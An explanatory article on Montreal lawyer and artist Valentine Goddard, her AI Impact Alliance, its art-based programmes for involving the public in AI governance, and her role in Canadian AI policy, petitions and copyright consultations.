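# Valentine Goddard on civic participation, the arts and democratic AI governance

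## Valentine Goddard and the AI Impact Alliance

Valentine Goddard is a Montreal lawyer, mediator and artist who works on the social consequences of artificial intelligence (AI). She argues that the public should help decide how AI develops, alongside governments and technology companies, and that artists and community organisations can involve the public. In 2017 she founded the AI Impact Alliance, a Canadian non-profit, to act on that view. She later sat on the federal government's Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence.

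In a report on public workshops, the Government of Canada (2022) quoted a definition of AI as the computing techniques that let a machine do tasks that usually take intelligence, such as reasoning or learning. AI governance means the laws, policies, standards and institutions that decide how people build and use such systems. If a public agency uses software to help decide who receives a benefit, for example, someone has to settle whether applicants may see the reasons for a refusal, who hears their appeals, and who checks the software for errors. Engineers can inform those choices, but they also depend on what a society owes its members. AI by All's open letter of October 2026, *Canada's National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, described AI governance as a matter of values, rights and trade-offs, and of who gets to help define the public interest.

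Civil society means organisations and groups outside government and business, such as charities, unions and community associations. The usual argument for giving them a role is that they know the people a policy will affect. The AI by All campaigners add that these groups can speak for people who will never enter an AI laboratory or a boardroom.

Generative AI produces text, images, sound or video after training on large collections of existing work. Artists made much of that work, so they have a direct stake in the rules. The Cultural Policy Hub, a research centre at OCAD University in Toronto, warns that when artists share their work online, others may mine and reuse it without permission, which could harm the artists' income and reputation. Most people first encountered generative AI through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, five years after Goddard founded the Alliance.

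### From law and mediation to AI

Goddard came to AI from legal and community work. The Thrival Festival introduced her as a member of the Quebec Bar, a certified mediator, an outreach programme coordinator and a visual artist. According to *Valentine Goddard*, her speaker biography for the Applied Machine Learning Days conference, she practised refugee, labour, social and administrative law, lobbied for better access to justice and taught comparative law in Japan. She also started and funded cultural mediation projects for human rights education. Cultural mediation, a common practice in Quebec, uses guided contact with art or heritage to draw in people who might otherwise stay away.

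Much of this carries over into her later position. Refugee claimants, dismissed workers and people refused a benefit all face a decision by a more powerful body, and their lawyer's job is often to obtain reasons, a hearing or an appeal. Mediators help the parties to a dispute shape an outcome themselves. In the human rights projects, she used culture to introduce a legal subject years before she proposed doing the same for AI.

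The festival and conference biographies share whole sentences, which suggests that Goddard supplied the text, so they count as a single self-description. When she wrote for Policy Options, a Canadian public affairs magazine, in early 2018, its editors credited her with more than 20 years' experience in community development. *Valentine Goddard*, her profile on The D-Word, a website for documentary film-makers, mentions an elected seat on the board of the Montreal Museum of Fine Arts.

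### The AI on a Social Mission conference

Goddard's first large public project on AI was a conference, AI on a Social Mission, held in Montreal in January 2018. IVADO's *AI on a Social Mission*, an events listing from a Montreal AI research consortium, gives the date as 25 January and lists tickets at $40 to $400. Start-ups and non-profits were to explain how they used AI for social purposes, and panels were to discuss open data, data management in non-profits, access to AI and its effect on human rights. Small groups from different disciplines would then sketch the kind of AI they wanted and practical steps towards it.

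In her *Policy Options* article the following month, Goddard described a two-day event, although IVADO had advertised only one day. She reported that it sold out and had about 200 participants, including 50 non-profits. The keynote speaker, Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who helped create modern machine learning, called AI "both a hope and a danger".

Goddard wanted the event to reach citizens through the community organisations that represent them. Her explanation of its purpose is the earliest version of this idea, which recurs throughout her later work. AI is complex enough to intimidate people, she wrote, and few citizens will join a technical debate unaided. A tenants' group or a food bank already has their trust and knows their problems, so it can bring their concerns to the debate and bring knowledge back. To do this, civil society needs the means to teach digital skills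 and to hold an open discussion about which values should go into policies, laws and, eventually, AI systems.

The participants' recommendations, as Goddard reported them, were mostly about institutions:

- An independent public body, perhaps an ombudsman or an auditing bureau, would hear citizens' complaints and recommend changes. Independent experts would audit systems that might affect access to public services.
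- An "Ethical AI" certificate, on the model of the standards of the International Organization for Standardization, would apply to any product that uses AI.
- A public body would hold data so that citizens and researchers could use it. Non-profits would get money for data analysis and could form "data co-ops", platforms through which communities share data and which they also own.
- New law would give people control over their data, protection against psychological manipulation, and a right to an explanation and an appeal when an algorithm puts their human rights at stake.
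- Tax breaks would reward collaboration across sectors, while a tax on profitable uses of data would help pay for public services and for AI research in the public interest.
- A Social Impact Index would rate what a company contributes to society, as a guide for investors and for governments deciding whether to fund it.

Goddard organised the conference and wrote this account of it. She described strong support for the certificate and a "resounding consensus" on access to data, but gave no votes and did not say which groups backed which proposal. The list is therefore better evidence of what she took from the discussions than of what 50 non-profits agreed on. Certification and shared control of data, both on the list, came back in the Alliance's plans for the arts in 2024.

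Neither the list nor IVADO's description of the panels mentions artists. The AI Impact Alliance later said that the conference had run to five editions and had included artists since its first programme in 2018. That may well be right, since neither the listing nor the article is a full programme. But in 2018 Goddard was arguing on behalf of community organisations, and art had no visible part in her argument.

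### How the Alliance's mission changed

The Alliance gives 2017 as its founding year, but the conference AI on a Social Mission was better known at first. *Policy Options* and the Thrival Festival both introduced Goddard as the conference's founder and did not mention the Alliance. The biography AMLD used for a 2019 event mentions both. It says the conference was meant to start a conversation across sectors and disciplines. It describes the Alliance as a non-profit "aimed at empowering civil society organizations with machine learning" that also worked to push policy towards ethical and sustainable AI.

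Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by a person. Empowering a charity with it means helping the charity use the technology, for example to analyse its own records and see which services reach the people who need them. This aim followed directly from the 2018 conference, where participants had asked for data tools for non-profits that serve vulnerable people. The sentence also mentioned the Alliance's interest in policy, but in its second half.

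In 2019 the Alliance also began Art Impact AI, a programme that asked artists across Canada what influence they wanted to have on AI. *AI for Good* (Gatewood, 2021), a summary written for Ohio University of an October 2020 podcast interview with Goddard, gave the Alliance's mission as "an ethical and responsible implementation" of AI, with no mention of machine learning for charities. In the interview, Goddard still argued that AI should be in the hands of organisations already working for their communities. She also said that art could help to shape governance, because it lets people feel what a situation is like and imagine a future they have not lived through.

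The D-Word profile, which is undated but mentions nothing from 2023 or later, shows the same mixture in the Alliance's daily work. The Alliance ran workshops, consultations and training to help organisations choose data strategies and AI tools and plan for the risks. It also ran the conference and Art Impact AI, both meant to promote an inclusive public discussion and "the participation of civil society in the governance of AI". So governance had become the main focus, and the Alliance still wanted to involve civil society.

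Two speaker biographies from 2023 or soon after present the change differently. MUTEK Forum's *Valentine Goddard*, from the professional programme of a Montreal digital arts festival, describes the Alliance's mission as making AI responsible and steering it towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that United Nations members adopted in 2015 for 2030. Startupfest's *Valentine Goddard*, from an entrepreneurs' festival in the same city, defines the Alliance by its use of "art-based approaches" to study AI's effects on society.

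The Alliance had completed this turn by 2024 or 2025. Its website gave its mission as ensuring that artists are present in discussions of AI governance, in Canada and abroad, and pressing governments to consult them on AI policies, regulations and laws. *Art-Laws 2025 Exhibit & Insights* (2025), the Alliance's programme for a symposium that March, describes the organisation more briefly as studying the social impact of AI and promoting "the vital role of art in ...".

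Over those six years, the Alliance had moved from helping people use AI to helping them govern it, and from working with community organisations in general to working with artists in particular. Its method was still to have a trusted go-between bring the public into a debate that would otherwise belong to specialists. But artists are a much narrower group than civil society, and a painter does not represent members as a union or a tenants' association does, so the later mission relies more on what art can do for an audience.

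In its 2024 call for applications, *AI Impact Alliance's The Art-Laws", 3 grants (fellowships for artists)*, the Alliance traced its "transdisciplinary bridge between art, AI, and research-creation" back to its founding in 2017. Goddard was already an artist by then, but the Alliance's 2019 mission statement does not mention art. Generative AI probably sped up the shift towards art, but it cannot fully explain it, since Art Impact AI began three years before ChatGPT. From 2023, the Alliance's programmes dealt increasingly with artists' incomes, their consent to the use of their work, and copyright.

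### Members, money and partners

The AI Impact Alliance is a non-profit with paying members. It has charged artists and cultural workers $10, organisations $75 to $250 and general members $250. Research laboratories paid $2,500 to $5,000, and "ambassadors", whose leadership role was open to discussion, paid $5,000 to $10,000. In return, the Alliance offered members training, contacts and access to resources. It also advertised courses that the Quebec Bar recognised.

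The Alliance's main named funder is the Canada Council for the Arts, the federal body that gives grants to artists and arts organisations. The Council supported the Art, AI, Law and Society Resource Cluster, which the Alliance set up in 2024 to monitor law and technology, train people in the arts and speak for the sector in public consultations. Art-Laws, part of the cluster, gave three artists $5,000 each to explore the legal and economic effects of generative AI. The Alliance said its mixture of public money and members' fees protected it, letting it "think without pressure" while a few large companies were promoting their systems to governments and artists. But the arrangement was also fragile, since the Alliance's 2025 symposium programme described the Council's support as a single "one-year round of funding".

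The launch had some outside support. AI Impact Alliance's press release, *Art, AI, Law & Society Resource Cluster* (2024), includes statements from CARFAC Ontario, a visual artists' association joining as a member, and Mass Culture, an arts research organisation joining as a community partner. Bengio also supported the launch, arguing that art helps people reflect together on the choices AI will force on them. A press release includes only praise, but both organisations publicly committed to a specific role.

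The Alliance makes larger claims about two academic bodies, which can be partly checked against outside sources. It describes itself as a founding member of OBVIA, Quebec's observatory on the social impacts of AI and digital technology. McGill University's *McGill participates in newly-launched coalition for responsible AI* reports that the Quebec government announced $7.5 million for the observatory in December 2018, to study AI's effects on individuals, organisations and communities and to advise decision-makers. Université Laval (2024) dates the observatory's creation to 2019, credits the initiative to Quebec's public research funds, and reports a further $15 million for 2023 to 2028. The observatory, which now writes its name as Obvia, counts more than 240 researchers.

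The Alliance is the only source for its title of "founding member" of the observatory. *Observatory on the social impacts of AI and digital technology*, a page by b-com, a French research institute that lists the observatory as a partner, identifies the founders as a group of 18 Quebec universities and colleges. It also mentions more than 110 members and partners, including community organisations. The Alliance could easily have joined as one of those partners at the beginning, and "founding member" may mean only that.

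The second claim is founding membership of a Consortium for Responsible AI, which the Alliance links to McGill, the Université du Québec à Montréal, Waterloo, Toronto Metropolitan and Western universities. Researchers from all five work in a training programme called Responsible AI, which appears to be the same body. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Our People*, the programme's staff page, confirms the connection but describes it more modestly. It lists Goddard, as founder of the Alliance, among collaborators from civil society, government and industry, not on the advisory board or among the key researchers. The relationship was still active in 2024, when Ebrahim Bagheri, the programme's contact for collaborators, endorsed the Resource Cluster.

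### Activity since 2025

The Alliance's most recent publicly dated event appears to be the free online symposium of 27 March 2025, the last in the Art-Laws series that the Canada Council funded. The Alliance then hoped for "other iterations". It later wrote on its website that the first edition had ended and that it was drafting observations and recommendations for future ones. That text survives in a grants directory, FundMyArt's *Responsible AI in the Arts*. No dated programme from 2026 has been found.

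On 19 November 2026, two federal ministers named the 12 members of a new Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence and Culture (Canadian Heritage, *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council*, 2026). Most come from trade associations, companies and universities, including Music Publishers Canada and the video game company Ubisoft. The council includes Pascale Landry, the head of Compétence Culture, who had presented a survey of Quebec artists' use of AI at the Alliance's symposium 20 months earlier. Neither Goddard nor anyone else representing the Alliance was named, but this is weak evidence that the small non-profit is no longer active, since the council has only 12 seats and its membership will rotate.

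## How art is meant to bring the public into AI governance

Goddard made her fullest case for art in *Emerging Scientific Orientations in Machine Learning System Design and Best Curatorial Practices*, a 2021 book chapter. She starts from the idea that AI involves political choices. Experts agree that AI should be fair, transparent and accountable, but they mean different things by those words, so someone has to choose between the meanings. She quotes Bengio's view that "the ordinary citizen needs to understand" such choices because the effects will reach everyone.

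Few citizens have had any part in writing ethical guidelines for AI so far. Goddard cites a 2019 survey of 84 sets of these guidelines. By her account, companies wrote or helped to write 54.7% of them and civil society organisations only 2%, though the second figure depends on which bodies count as civil society. This matters to her because judges and politicians use the guidelines to decide what is acceptable. She also draws on the historian Steve Wurtzler's work on early sound technology in the United States. Large companies pooled their patents and promoted the technology as a public necessity, while its independent and educational uses were forgotten. She expects the same to happen with AI unless governments intervene.

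Goddard next draws on Quebec's Civil Code, under which consent to a contract is valid only if it is free and informed. She applies this to people's consent to the use of their data, and more loosely to a society's acceptance of AI, since people who do not understand how a choice will affect them have not really agreed to it. She sees art as a way to inform them, and cites research by Niskar and colleagues, who found the arts among the most effective ways to help a large and varied public understand a new technology. A story or an image can show who gains and who loses under a rule, and a non-expert can judge that without knowing how the software works.

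The comparison with contracts works better for individual decisions than for collective ones, because someone who understands a privacy notice can refuse to sign it, but nobody can opt out of a national AI strategy. Even if art gives people the understanding they need, they still require a vote, a hearing or a representative to act on it.

### Artists as go-betweens and as workers

Goddard also argues that artists deserve a say because AI affects their work. In the notes to *Algorithmic Frontiers*, her 2024 online exhibition, she recalls that Google's AI company DeepMind approached her about a generative art project. She writes that its budget gave 5% to the artist and the rest to AI research and "disguised lobbying", and she refused. She thinks companies can support artists' experiments with AI but should pay more for the work, and that artists must have a place in regulating the technology.

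This is a separate argument, and it would apply equally to translators or call-centre workers. It supports hearing artists as an affected group, but doesn't show that they are especially able to speak to or for the public. The argument about public understanding would hold even if artists never lost a commission to AI, but it only supports asking them to explain the issues, not giving them a share in the decision. The two arguments can also conflict, since artists whose income is at stake have a reason to show one side of a dilemma more sympathetically than the other.

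### From workshops to grants

The Alliance first put the idea into practice on a large scale in 2019, with Art Impact AI. AI Impact Alliance's *What we do* gives the Alliance's own count of more than 250 artists involved. Vocke's *Country-wide workshops teach artists about artificial intelligence*, a Global News television item from Saskatoon, confirms that the workshops took place and that the Alliance was collecting artists' views as well as teaching them. Artists from communities with little presence in the AI industry also designed games for the programme, which players used to discuss facial recognition, recommendation systems and software that helps officials or managers make decisions. Goddard then wrote a report with observations and recommendations, which the Alliance credits with influencing United Nations policy.

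The Alliance next tried to reach the public directly. AI Impact Alliance's *The Art + AI Platform* describes a virtual gallery where citizens could view artists' work on AI, comment and receive replies. The third AI on a Social Mission conference, in November 2020, raised $15,000 for the gallery, and the app reached a test version.

Art-Laws, in 2024 and 2025, was smaller and more selective, with only three grants. Applicants needed no experience of AI, and AI Impact Alliance's *Knowledge Sharing* promised workshops and meetings every two months with a network of experts. A jury that included Goddard chose the three with a scoring grid based on eight best practices. These are presumably the eight that Goddard had published in *Algorithmic Frontiers* that March, which call for:

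1. Art that acknowledges the politics of AI and contributes to governing it.
2. Scenarios that give people a sense that they can act, without dystopia or panic.
3. Interactive or immersive work that helps people learn together.
4. Projects that treat inclusion as part of good design. Juries might ask who leads a project and who benefits most.
5. Public art in all sorts of neighbourhoods, and less of it in institutions.
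6. Credit for the many sources of knowledge behind a shared work.
7. Authentic work with concrete aims, such as human rights or reconciliation with Indigenous peoples.
8. Policies that respect artists' intellectual property and moral rights (an author's rights to credit and to object when others distort a work), as well as cultural intellectual property.

The 2021 chapter had only the first seven items. Goddard added artists' rights after generative AI had become a threat to their income, so the list now combines her two arguments. She cites research for some of the older items. Sommer and Klöckner found that audiences responded most to works that showed the personal consequences of a problem and their own role in it. In an exploratory study, people learned best from immersive installations when others were present. The first finding comes from environmental psychology and the second from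 research on learning, so applying them to AI governance is Goddard's inference.

According to the AI Impact Alliance, the winning projects dealt with more than artists' incomes. Quelemia Sparrow, an actor, director and playwright from the Musqueam First Nation, examined AI's role in Indigenous storytelling and who controls cultural knowledge once it becomes data. Natacha Clitandre, a visual artist, explored how AI and large collections of data could change cities and people's sense of belonging in them. Eija Loponen-Stephenson, an interdisciplinary artist, looked at the value and authorship of abstract expressionist painting now that AI can generate something similar.

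Three online symposia accompanied the grants. AI Impact Alliance's *Events* gives the programme of the first, which was held on 26 and 27 November 2024 and covered gender, generative AI and culture. The grantees met the public on the first evening. The four panels the next day were on cultural erasure, chatbots, music and crafts, and intellectual property. Most of the 14 listed speakers were lawyers or academics. The symposium on 23 January 2025 was about the trade-off between generative AI's creative potential and its energy use.

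At the last one, on 27 March, the grantees were to present their work. A panel on engaging citizens followed, with Dominique Leclerc, who directed a play about AI at Montreal's Théâtre Duceppe, and Annie Roy, who makes social art in public places. The AI Impact Alliance advertised it to curators and to "anyone hoping to engage citizens". Art-Laws was therefore mostly preparing artists and curators to reach the public, which would benefit only later, if they took what they had learned to an audience.

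The AI Impact Alliance uses creative work to campaign, probe the law and criticise the economics of AI, with the aim of influencing cultural policy and the rules for AI. It calls this approach creativism. Its methods include interactive storytelling, speculative design (inventing objects or scenes from a possible future for people to discuss) and building trial AI systems with non-specialists. The Alliance also aims to subvert "extractive" AI systems and win artists a fairer share of the money.

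Goddard's creativism is openly partisan. In her chapter she quotes the novelist Chinua Achebe, who said that people who warn artists against politics are usually happy with things as they are. That is a good defence of political art, but it gives less support to the claim that art helps citizens judge for themselves, because they would also need to hear the other side.

### Inside *Algorithmic Frontiers*

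Goddard's most developed example is PearAI.Art, an app that invited women to redefine femininity, beauty and imperfection in nine words. She and her collaborators built it after a 2019 experiment in which she gave an early image generator three words, for woman, beauty and imperfection, and it produced something shaped like a pear. Goddard reported that the app collected nearly 2,000 words from more than 40 countries in about a month. Many were about strength, empathy, trees and oceans. By 2024 the list had grown to almost 3,000 words.

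She hoped that researchers could use the words to reduce gender bias in image generators. These systems learn from pictures paired with written descriptions, but her list had no pictures. It could have supplied better labels or prompts, though there is no sign that it changed a model. In 2024, Goddard wrote that the project's technical paper was out of date but that the bias persisted.

The words worked better as material for art. In March 2023 the Mozilla Foundation (2023), a non-profit that campaigns for a healthier internet, made Pear AI one of 11 winners of its Creative Media Awards, worth US$15,000 to US$30,000. The result was *Algorithmic Frontiers*, an online exhibition of 12 works that opened on 8 March 2024. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) described the words as a training dataset for the art. Judging by Goddard's own notes, the connection was looser. She took themes from the words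 and painted some of them into the pictures, but made most of the images by feeding her own paintings, drawings and films into commercial generators and reworking the output.

Visitors can open the works in any order. Each comes with notes on what inspired it, how Goddard made it and which policy questions it raises. In the notes for *Algorithmic Molds*, a self-portrait, she describes trying to depict other women. She spent a couple of hours giving one figure darker skin, age lines and silver hair, and the software erased these changes in seconds. Other programs sexualised her drawings.

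Goddard bases her policy point on the wasted hours. People whom the software misrepresents have to put in more time, more money and more of their own art to get a fair picture of themselves, and the platform can then profit from the extra material. She asks visitors what an acceptable solution would be. This is the exhibition's best illustration of her theory because it turns a general complaint about bias into a practical question of who should pay to correct it, and people can have an opinion on that without understanding neural networks.

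*Feet in the Water* is less convincing. Goddard fed the video generator Runway material from a film she had begun after her mother's death. Runway's terms left her ownership of her work but allowed the company to learn and make money from it. She raises the good question of whether the law should make platforms share the benefits. But she relied on ChatGPT to explain the contract, and when its answer implied that machines can be creative, she attributed this to the commercial interests behind it. Visitors cannot check ChatGPT's explanation of the contract or Goddard's explanation of its answer.

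Some other questions have no obvious answer. For *Peace & Doves*, Goddard asked an AI image generator for a dove in the style of Picasso. She wonders whether copying a rich, dead artist who used women's bodies for inspiration is less of a theft. She would register the copyright in *Whale's Breath*, which she painted digitally over an AI variation of her own film, but not in some of her other works. She asks visitors whether they agree.

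After the tour, visitors can explore a map of the contributed words or question a chatbot that draws its answers from policy documents and artworks Goddard selected. They can also sign a "guest book" on Pol.is, a website where people post short opinions and vote on one another's. The first comments look anonymous, but Goddard tells visitors that she wrote them.

Goddard chose the questions, the background reading and the opening opinions. In the notes to *Social Fabric* she also recommends policies, including stronger copyright protection and a ban on companies using public money to influence AI rules, but she does not present the companies' case. Visitors get a well-informed advocate's view and a chance to reply, though nobody in government has promised to read the replies.

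*Algorithmic Frontiers* also departs from two of Goddard's best practices, using public places and learning with others. It is a website, which most people presumably visit alone, though she suggests taking it to a book club or a video call with friends.

### Evidence that the method works

There appears to be no published evaluation of what people learned from Art Impact AI, Art-Laws or *Algorithmic Frontiers*, and no public summary of the Pol.is discussion. A basic test would ask people about a dilemma before and after they saw the art, and compare their answers with those of people who had read a plain explanation instead. Goddard's pictures come with so much text that, without this comparison, it would be unclear whether visitors learned from the paintings or from the notes.

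Bengio's endorsement of the Resource Cluster is the closest thing to outside evidence. In the statement, which the AI Impact Alliance published, he also said that ChatGPT had forced him to confront "the possibility of existential risks" and had changed his plans. He is a leading authority on AI but not on how people learn from art, and he offered no results. His motive also differs in emphasis from Goddard's, since she advises artists to avoid fear and he was responding to a frightening possibility.

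Evidence of an effect on policy is thin and indirect. The Cultural Policy Hub named the Alliance among several research partners in its submission on Canada's new AI strategy. Playback's *How the creative industries can be active in Canada's AI strategy* (2025) reported that the Hub recommended an advisory council on AI and culture, as well as public education campaigns that use the arts. The federal government announced such a council in March 2026, according to Lexpert's *Federal government to launch artificial intelligence and culture advisory council*. The Alliance contributed to research behind a similar proposal, but this is far from showing that an artwork, or even the Alliance, changed the government's mind.

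### Artists and citizens chosen by lot

Neither the artists in Goddard's programmes nor the people who signed her 2023 petition can speak for artists in general, let alone the public, because both groups selected themselves. To receive an Art-Laws grant, artists had to hear about the programme, want to explore AI and satisfy a jury that favoured political art. The petition's signatures show that people support a demand, but not how common their view is.

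Sortition, or choosing citizens by lot, is meant to solve this problem. Organisers invite people at random and usually adjust the group to match the population in age, sex and other respects. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, brought together a small panel of this kind alongside the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, according to its *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The panel's members followed the debates as they happened and took part in fringe events.

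Connected by Data offered that panel as a model for a Citizens' Track at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting that began in Geneva in July 2026. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies proposes connecting local assemblies around the world to such meetings through "docking points", where those in charge would hear and consider citizens' conclusions. In *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat*, Davies and Colom (2025) mention other routes, including online tools and citizen rapporteurs in the negotiating rooms. They also warn that AI companies could co-opt the process if they funded it.

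The track is still at an early stage. Connected by Data (2026) and its partners launched it at a Geneva roundtable on 7 July. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* announced a session for the following day to design the practical next steps.

Many people invited by lottery to join a panel decline, a small panel may include nobody from a given minority, and the organisers still choose the questions and the experts. A panel also informs only its members, whereas a play or a website can reach thousands. Art could therefore make an issue familiar to many people before a randomly chosen panel examines it with evidence from several sides. Goddard's programmes have mostly lacked a formal route into government decisions. Her own seat on the federal Advisory Council was the closest they came to one.

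Her best reply to the charge of self-selection is that nobody else in AI policy is representative either. Ministers meet technology companies without requiring proof that they speak for the public. In Ireland, Beta Festival's *AI Art Assembly* (2025) found that official consultations on AI had largely favoured the technology industry, with "no substantive direct representation" from arts and culture. Britain's official industrial categories count film, television and music as part of the digital sector but leave out the visual arts, so a policy based on them can promote creative technology and still overlook artists.

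Besides explaining AI to others, artists have gained a practical influence over it that does not depend on their representing anyone. The artist Mat Dryhurst, a contributor to *Why technology needs artists* (Andrews and Hawcroft, 2025), a British Council collection of 40 international perspectives, helped to found Spawning with the musician Holly Herndon. Spawning lets people withhold their work from AI training, and the image-generator company Stability AI adopted its opt-out system.

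The Irish assembly suggests how Goddard's approach might become more deliberative. At its second meeting, in November 2025, up to 100 artists, researchers, policymakers, educators and members of the public sat at ten tables, each led by one person from the arts and one from technology. They spent two hours discussing the problems AI creates for the arts and possible remedies. The organisers chose the mix at each table, so the participants, like those in Art-Laws, were not a representative sample of the public, but they had to discuss the issues with people from other fields. They asked for a national AI advisory council with a dedicated arts branch, and Beta Festival planned to send the findings to Ireland's existing AI Advisory Council. The assembly's report, published in May 2026, also warned that without "structural follow-through" such discussions would become repetitive and people would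 tire of them.

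## Goddard's part in Canadian AI policy

Goddard took part in Canadian policy most directly as a member of the federal Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 she also ran a petition, the Art Impact AI Coalition, calling for artists to have a say in decisions on AI. Parliament was then studying a bill to regulate AI, and the government was about to consult the public on how copyright law should deal with AI.

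### The Advisory Council

The federal government created the Advisory Council in 2019. The Council advises Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) but cannot make rules. According to ISED's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, its remit covers research, safety, standards and the government's own use of AI, as well as AI's effects on jobs, culture, democracy and national security.

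The industry minister appoints the Council's volunteer members for two-year terms and may renew them for another two years. Members meet by video four to six times a year. ISED prepares the agenda with the co-chairs, writes up the meetings and must approve any report before it is published. Members can raise concerns directly with senior officials, but ISED decides how much of the discussion is made public.

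Most members also speak only for themselves, and may not represent their organisations or use their seats to benefit an organisation. If the same rule applied in 2023, Goddard could argue for artists at a meeting, but not as a delegate of the Alliance or of the people who had signed her petition.

Neither ISED nor the AI Impact Alliance seems to have published the dates of her membership of the Council. She described herself as a member in June 2023, and the Alliance still called her one on its website after it set up the Resource Cluster in 2024. The government renewed the Council in November 2021 and changed its membership in March 2025. She had probably left by then, and ISED's August 2026 list of members does not include her. She may have stopped taking an active part earlier, because the Council appears not to have met between November 2023 and June 2025.

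ISED's *Meeting summaries*, which start in November 2021, do not attribute points to individual members, so they do not show what Goddard said or whether she agreed with the other points.

Generative AI was a main subject in 2023. In April, shortly after an open letter warned of the dangers of giant AI experiments, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, asked the Council what Canada should do. Members suggested watermarks to identify AI output, a public awareness campaign and taxes on certain systems that replace people. In September they discussed a voluntary code of conduct for companies. They stressed democratic governance and objected to treating fairness as only a data problem, since a model's design can also be unfair. None of the summaries mentions artists or copyright.

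Public engagement received more attention. A working group on public awareness consulted people across Canada in spring 2021 and recommended literacy campaigns and sustained dialogue. By June 2023 it was proposing three priorities for the government: awareness campaigns, money for AI initiatives (especially in rural areas) and "deep citizen engagement on key policies". The Council supported all three, and the group's co-chairs were to write to the minister. In November the Council approved a report on engagement sessions with Indigenous people.

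This was close to what Goddard had been asking for since 2018, but ISED's *Public Awareness Working Group* does not list her as a member. The group's members came mainly from universities, AI institutes, education charities and business associations. The summaries do not cover what the minister did about the three priorities.

### The turn towards industry

In March 2025 the government announced what it called a refreshed membership for the Council. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ottawa shakes up AI advisory group with star researchers and big companies*, described a stronger focus on industry. The new members included executives from the AI start-ups Cohere and AltaML, the consulting firm CGI and the retailer Canadian Tire. AltaML's Nicole Janssen said the Council now had more business representatives, and she expected them to push for speed. The government moved much of the discussion of AI's dangers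 to a separate group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio.

The Government of Canada promised "a diverse range of perspectives" from the new Council in *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). ISED's *Member biographies* listed 11 people in August 2026. Five worked for companies and five for AI institutes, universities or research bodies. The eleventh, Natiea Vinson, headed the First Nations Technology Council. None came from an arts organisation, although Valérie Pisano, who runs the Montreal AI institute Mila, was once chief talent officer at Cirque du Soleil.

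The Council's agenda had also changed by its June 2025 meeting, where members discussed how the public service could adopt AI faster and how Canada could use the G7 to promote its AI companies. Culture and democracy are still in the Council's remit, but few of its members now work mainly on either.

### The petition

Goddard ran the Art Impact AI Coalition on Change.org. The Mozilla Foundation's *Algorithmic Frontiers explores the collision of art and algorithms* summarised the coalition's demands as representation and equity for artists in generative AI, with eight general guidelines. Representation meant having a say in decisions, and equity presumably included a fair share of the money.

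Goddard also questioned corporate influence. In June 2023 she wrote to several AI research institutes, apparently to ask whether they limited who could receive their funding or recommend public policy. She reported that at least one had no such limits and guessed that the others had none either. "Just asking seems to bother," she added. Her later proposal to stop companies using public money to influence AI rules addresses the same problem.

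The petition grew mostly through arts organisations. Goddard (2023) told supporters in *Vagues de soutien* on 17 June that the petition would reach 1,400 signatures that day. About 300 had come from illustrators and from artists in eastern Quebec, after Illustration Québec and Culture Bas-Saint-Laurent shared the petition with their networks. That summer, Goddard reported that more organisations had joined and that she would meet SODEC, Quebec's funding agency for cultural businesses, and the Quebec Innovation Council in August.

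The petition then grew more slowly, reaching almost 2,000 signatures in November and ending with 2,075, according to Change.org's *Creative Economy*. About two thirds of the signatures had arrived by mid-June 2023. In March 2024 Goddard announced that the petition would soon close because it had reached its goal of 2,000. On 25 April she declared victory and told supporters about the Alliance's new Resource Cluster. The cluster was useful to artists who wanted training or advice, but it was run by the Alliance and did not give them a say in government decisions.

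In the petition's 17 June update, Goddard wrote that she had asked, as a member of the Advisory Council, for the petition to go on the agenda of the Council's next meeting, and that the Council had accepted. She expected it to discuss artists' intellectual property and privacy as well.

The Council met 12 days later. ISED's summary of that meeting covers draft guidance on how federal employees should use generative AI and the working group's three priorities. It does not mention the petition, and neither do the summaries for September and November. The summaries are short, so they may have omitted a brief discussion. Goddard's update is good evidence that somebody agreed to her request, but there is no independent evidence that the discussion took place or led to any advice.

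### Did the petition lead to public consultations?

The Alliance lists the petition among its achievements and says it "has resulted in a significant number of large-scale consultations" on generative AI, but does not name them. The most obvious candidate is the federal consultation on copyright and generative AI, which opened on 12 October 2023, four months after Goddard's request to the Council.

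The timing is consistent with the petition having influenced the consultation, but the Government of Canada's report on the results described the consultation as a continuation of fact-finding that had started in 2021, two years before the petition. The report also referred to concerns from a growing number of people and organisations in the cultural industries. Creators objected that AI companies were using their work without consent, credit or payment. Technology companies also had reason to want an answer, because they were unsure how copyright law applied to them.

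Goddard's petition was one of several sources of pressure, and not the largest. The Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions (CDCE, or CDEC in French) has more than 50 member organisations, which by its own count represent over 350,000 creators and nearly 3,000 cultural businesses. In its response to the consultation, the CDCE (2024) asked that the cultural sector be included in all Canadian discussions of AI governance. This was very close to the petition's main demand, but the coalition had far more people behind it.

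A second candidate is the 2023 consultation on the voluntary code of conduct. The reasons officials gave the Advisory Council for it had little to do with artists. They said they wanted safeguards in place before Parliament passed its AI bill, and that the consultation would also inform Canada's work with other countries.

So the petition may have helped persuade officials that artists cared about the issue, but "resulted in" is too strong. To support that claim, the Alliance would need something like a briefing note or a statement from an official that gave the petition as a reason for consulting.

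There is better evidence that Goddard helped people respond once the copyright consultation had opened. In *Generative AI in Arts*, Goddard (2023) reminded the petition's signatories on 27 November that they had a week left to respond, and sent them a toolkit from the Cultural Policy Hub at OCAD University. The toolkit explained the main questions and linked to the government's survey. Goddard had joined the Hub as an affiliate and contributed to the discussions behind the toolkit.

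The toolkit was available only in English. In *Generative AI in Arts*, AI Impact Alliance apologised to French speakers, citing everyone's very small budgets and very tight deadlines, and directed them to other groups. The government eventually kept the consultation open until 15 January 2024. But the episode shows why a consultation open to anyone can still favour large companies, which have lawyers ready to reply, while a small arts group may struggle to translate the questions in time.

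Some of Goddard's views may also have reached the government through the university. OCAD's submission to ISED's *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* mentions a working group of outside experts that the Hub had organised. Her contribution would be hard to separate from theirs.

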